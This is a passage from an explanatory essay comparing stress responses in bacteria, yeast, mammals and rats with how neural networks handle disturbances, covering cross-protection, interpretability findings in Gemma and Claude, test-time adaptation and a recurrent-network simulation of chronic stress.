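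In *E. coli*, ppGpp also helps raise the level of RpoS, a protein that directs the cell's gene-reading machinery to several hundred stress genes. Growing cells make little RpoS and break it down quickly. Starvation, high salt and other stresses increase its production or slow its breakdown, so different stresses act through the same protein.

Mammalian cells have an integrated stress response that converges on eIF2α, part of a protein complex that cells need to begin making most proteins. Four enzymes respond to different problems:

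- PERK responds to misfolded proteins in the compartment where cells fold many of them.
- GCN2 responds to a shortage of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.
- PKR responds to viral RNA.
- HRI responds to a shortage of haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin.

Each of these enzymes attaches a phosphate group to eIF2α, which reduces protein production overall but increases production of a few proteins, including ATF4. The instructions for ATF4 contain decoy starting points that normally keep ribosomes from reaching the real one. When less eIF2α is available, ribosomes pass over the decoys more often and make more ATF4, which switches on defence genes. Yeast has a simpler version of this response with only one of the four enzymes, Gcn2.

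A stress response that helps for a short time can do harm if it never stops. Gasch notes that many diseases and injuries keep the integrated stress response permanently active in mammals, so researchers have become interested in drugs that suppress it. She adds that it is unclear what happens when a drug suppresses the response but leaves the underlying stress in place.

### Protection against the next stress

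A mild stress can help yeast survive a later stress that would normally kill it, even if the second stress is of a different kind. Biologists call this cross-protection. When growing cells lack the proteins Msn2 and Msn4, they survive a single stress about as well as normal cells do, but a mild stress often fails to make them resistant to a severe one. Researchers can also produce some cross-protection by activating Msn2 and Msn4 artificially, which makes cells resistant to a variety of stresses.

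The response seems to prepare the cell for the next stress more than it helps with the current one. New proteins take time to make, so they may arrive too late to help with a sudden shock. This preparation could explain why earlier experiments found that mutants without Msn2 and Msn4 were more sensitive to extreme stress. Some of those experiments used dense cultures that had run out of their preferred sugar. Gasch suggests that this shortage had already activated Msn2 and Msn4 in the normal cells, protecting them before the test began.

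Preparing for stress can slow a cell's growth. The mutants grow as fast as normal cells in good conditions, but faster during non-lethal heat or exposure to ethanol, acid or alkali. Gasch attributes the difference to normal cells' burden of making hundreds of additional proteins.

In animals, adapting to one stress can reduce resistance to others. In *Experimental Evidence Supporting the Conception of "Adaptation Energy"*, Selye (1938) gave rats gradually increasing doses of one drug for more than two weeks, then a high dose of the same drug or a different one. The table compares deaths in groups of six rats. For tests with a different drug, it counts deaths up to when all the adapted rats had died.

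| Drug used for adaptation | Drug in the test | Deaths among adapted rats | Deaths among other rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline | Adrenaline | 0 | 3 |
| Adrenaline | Atropine | 6 | 2 |
| Adrenaline | Formaldehyde | 6 | 1 |
| Morphine | Morphine | 0 | 3 |
| Morphine | Dinitrophenol | 6 | 1 |

Selye explained this by assuming that an animal has a limited supply of "adaptation energy", which it uses up in adapting to the first drug. But the rats could also have died because weeks of rising doses had weakened them, or because the first drug had made the second more toxic. Drug interactions can't be the whole explanation, however, because Selye reported similar losses of resistance in rats he had adapted to exercise or cold.

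Timing may partly explain why these results differ from cross-protection in yeast. Selye had found that resistance to other agents increased during the alarm reaction but disappeared soon afterwards, while resistance to the original agent remained high. A general response may thus protect animals against many agents for a short time, before a more specific adaptation replaces it.

### Brakes and switches in networks

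The circuit that detects injected concepts in Gemma3-27B resembles the yeast response in that many evidence carriers converge on the same gates. But yeast responds in a similar way to heat, salt, starvation and chemical damage, while the gate experiments cover only one kind of disturbance. To respond as broadly as yeast, the same gates would also have to respond to misspelled text, missing knowledge and random changes to the activations. In tests on three other models, random vectors produced no more reports than normal runs did, so those models seem unlikely to respond this broadly.

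Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal circuit resembles the yeast stress response in a different way. Its features for familiar names inhibit its "can't answer" features, much as PKA and TORC1 inhibit Msn2 and Msn4 in good conditions. Stress turns on the yeast pathway by actively lowering the activity of PKA and TORC1. In Claude, an unfamiliar name may only fail to activate the inhibiting features, although features for unfamiliar names also promote refusal.

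An image classifier's fallback to a constant prediction involves neither a brake nor a switch, only a loss of signal.

The bacterial response suggests another mechanism to look for in a classifier, a component that measures the length of the activations and responds when it is unusually low. Blur, sketches and new classes often weaken the activations, so this component could respond to all three without recognising any of them. It would miss adversarial images and impulse noise that strengthen the activations. Layer normalization already measures the spread of the activations, but it rescales every input by the same rule and triggers no further response. Detectors based on the feature norm react to an unusual length, but engineers add them outside the network.

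### Change over time and recovery

Biological stress responses develop over time. In yeast, the activity of defence genes overshoots and then settles at a new level, while the proteins they encode build up more gradually. Some of the genes that become more active limit the response. Repeated measurements after a stress can reveal differences that a single measurement misses. Armario and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats had similar hormone levels immediately after strong electric shocks and immediately after immobilisation. The levels differed clearly during recovery, which showed that immobilisation was the more severe stressor.

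The speed of a disturbance can also matter more than its total size. In an experiment on dogs, losing 10 millilitres of blood per kilogram of body weight in about 90 seconds activated the adrenal glands. Losing the same amount over about half an hour did not, perhaps because the body had time to compensate.

A standard image classifier has no equivalent of these stages because it processes each image from scratch. After 1,000 blurred photographs, it gives the next one the same output it would have given at the start. It can't respond to how quickly its inputs change or recover from a change. Activations in a language model can move back towards their usual path after a researcher displaces them, but this happens from layer to layer within one pass through the network.

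A network with fixed weights can still change its state if earlier inputs affect how it processes later ones. A language model can use its activations for earlier tokens when processing later ones, so it can respond differently to the same words later in a text. For example, the neuron in GPT-2 Small that lowers confidence becomes more active when a passage repeats. This change lasts only while the earlier text remains in the model's context, so a new conversation starts without it unless the prompt includes that text.

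Engineers can also make a network adjust during use, which they call test-time adaptation. Some methods recompute the batch normalization statistics on corrupted images, and others update some of the weights. This resembles a cell's adjustment to new conditions, but the engineers choose when it happens and what can change. The gain from recomputing the statistics nearly disappeared on a mixture of corruptions, so this method is more like adaptation to one stress than a general response.

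### Looking for benefit and cross-protection

The benefit of a stress response can be easy to miss. In the yeast experiments, researchers found the benefit of Msn2 and Msn4 only by applying one stress after another. If they had tested one stress at a time, they would have concluded that the proteins slow growth without improving survival.

Experiments on networks usually disturb each input once, so they could miss a delayed benefit in a language model, where earlier text can affect how the model handles later text. An ordinary image classifier can't have such a benefit, because nothing carries over to the next image. Researchers could test a language model by placing lightly misspelled text early in the context and then disturbing the model in an unrelated way, such as by adding random vectors to its activations while it solves a problem. For comparison, they would repeat the test with correctly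 spelled text of the same length. If the misspelled text helped only with further misspellings, the model might simply have learned a spelling pattern from the context. If it also helped with the random vectors, that would be a form of cross-protection.

The transfer of robustness between perturbations is a looser comparison, because training on one kind of noise changes a network's weights permanently, while a mild stress changes which proteins a yeast cell makes but not its genes. Training against one perturbation can also make a network less robust to another, which resembles what Selye found in rats, but this can happen without any general resource running out.

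### A simulation of chronic stress

In *Modelling Chronic Stress as Excitation—Inhibition Perturbation in Recurrent Working-Memory Networks*, Diaz, Beyer and Hesse (2026) used artificial networks to simulate how long-term stress affects a brain circuit. They did not look for a general stress response in the networks themselves.

Diaz and colleagues used recurrent networks, in which the activity at one moment affects the activity at the next. Each network had 200 units, 80 per cent of which could only excite other units and 20 per cent of which could only inhibit them. The task was to identify the larger of two signals separated by a delay, so the network had to store the first signal. To imitate an effect of chronic stress in rats and mice, they strengthened the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units by different random amounts.

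They trained 50 networks normally and another 50 with the stronger inhibition. The table shows average accuracy in tests with normal inhibition and with inhibition about 25 per cent stronger. Training delays ranged from 400 to 900 milliseconds, and the longer test delays from 1,200 to 1,800 milliseconds.

| Delay and inhibition in the test | Normal training | Training with stronger inhibition |
|---|---|---|
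| Trained delays, normal inhibition | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Trained delays, stronger inhibition | 69.4% | 95.5% |
| Longer delays, normal inhibition | 78.8% | 67.3% |
| Longer delays, stronger inhibition | 60.6% | 69.5% |

Training with stronger inhibition almost completely protected the networks at familiar delays. It also made them perform worse at longer delays under normal inhibition, even though the training objective did not require this. Diaz and colleagues compare this drop in performance to the inflexible behaviour of chronically stressed animals.

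The networks' weights stayed fixed after training, so the protection does not show a response that stress switches on. Diaz and colleagues note that one might therefore call the networks robust rather than resilient. Under stronger inhibition, the activity of the protected networks stayed closer to its usual path. Their training had therefore made them less sensitive to this change, and the researchers don't claim that it protects against others. They did compare eight changes to the networks' connections and units, but only to find out which one best reproduced the effects of stress on the brain.

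### What selection and training reward

Natural selection can maintain a response that a cell seldom uses if enough of its ancestors needed it. Gasch and her colleagues propose that changing environments preserve the yeast response because its protection against later stresses outweighs the burden it places on the cell. In a constant, favourable environment, selection would do little to preserve Msn2 and Msn4, since cells without them grow just as fast.

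Training has a stricter version of this limitation. Suppose a network contains a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example and would become active only on disturbed inputs. The gradient for each outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, and the gradient for each incoming weight is proportional to the slope of the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs. Both gradients are therefore zero throughout training, so gradient descent can't shape this unit into an emergency response. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would gradually weaken the unit.

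A network can still acquire such a response if its training includes disturbances or if the components that produce the response are useful for something else. For example, ordinary text contains many repetitions, so training can produce a neuron that prevents overconfidence on them. Gemma's gates were probably a by-product of preference training, which may be why they have no known benefit to the model's other work.

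To learn cross-protection, a network would need to carry information from one disturbance to the next, and its training would need to include sequences in which a mild disturbance made a different one more likely later. Responding to the first could then lower the loss on the second. Training on varied disturbances in random order would not be enough, because preparing for the next one would have no advantage over being equally robust all the time.
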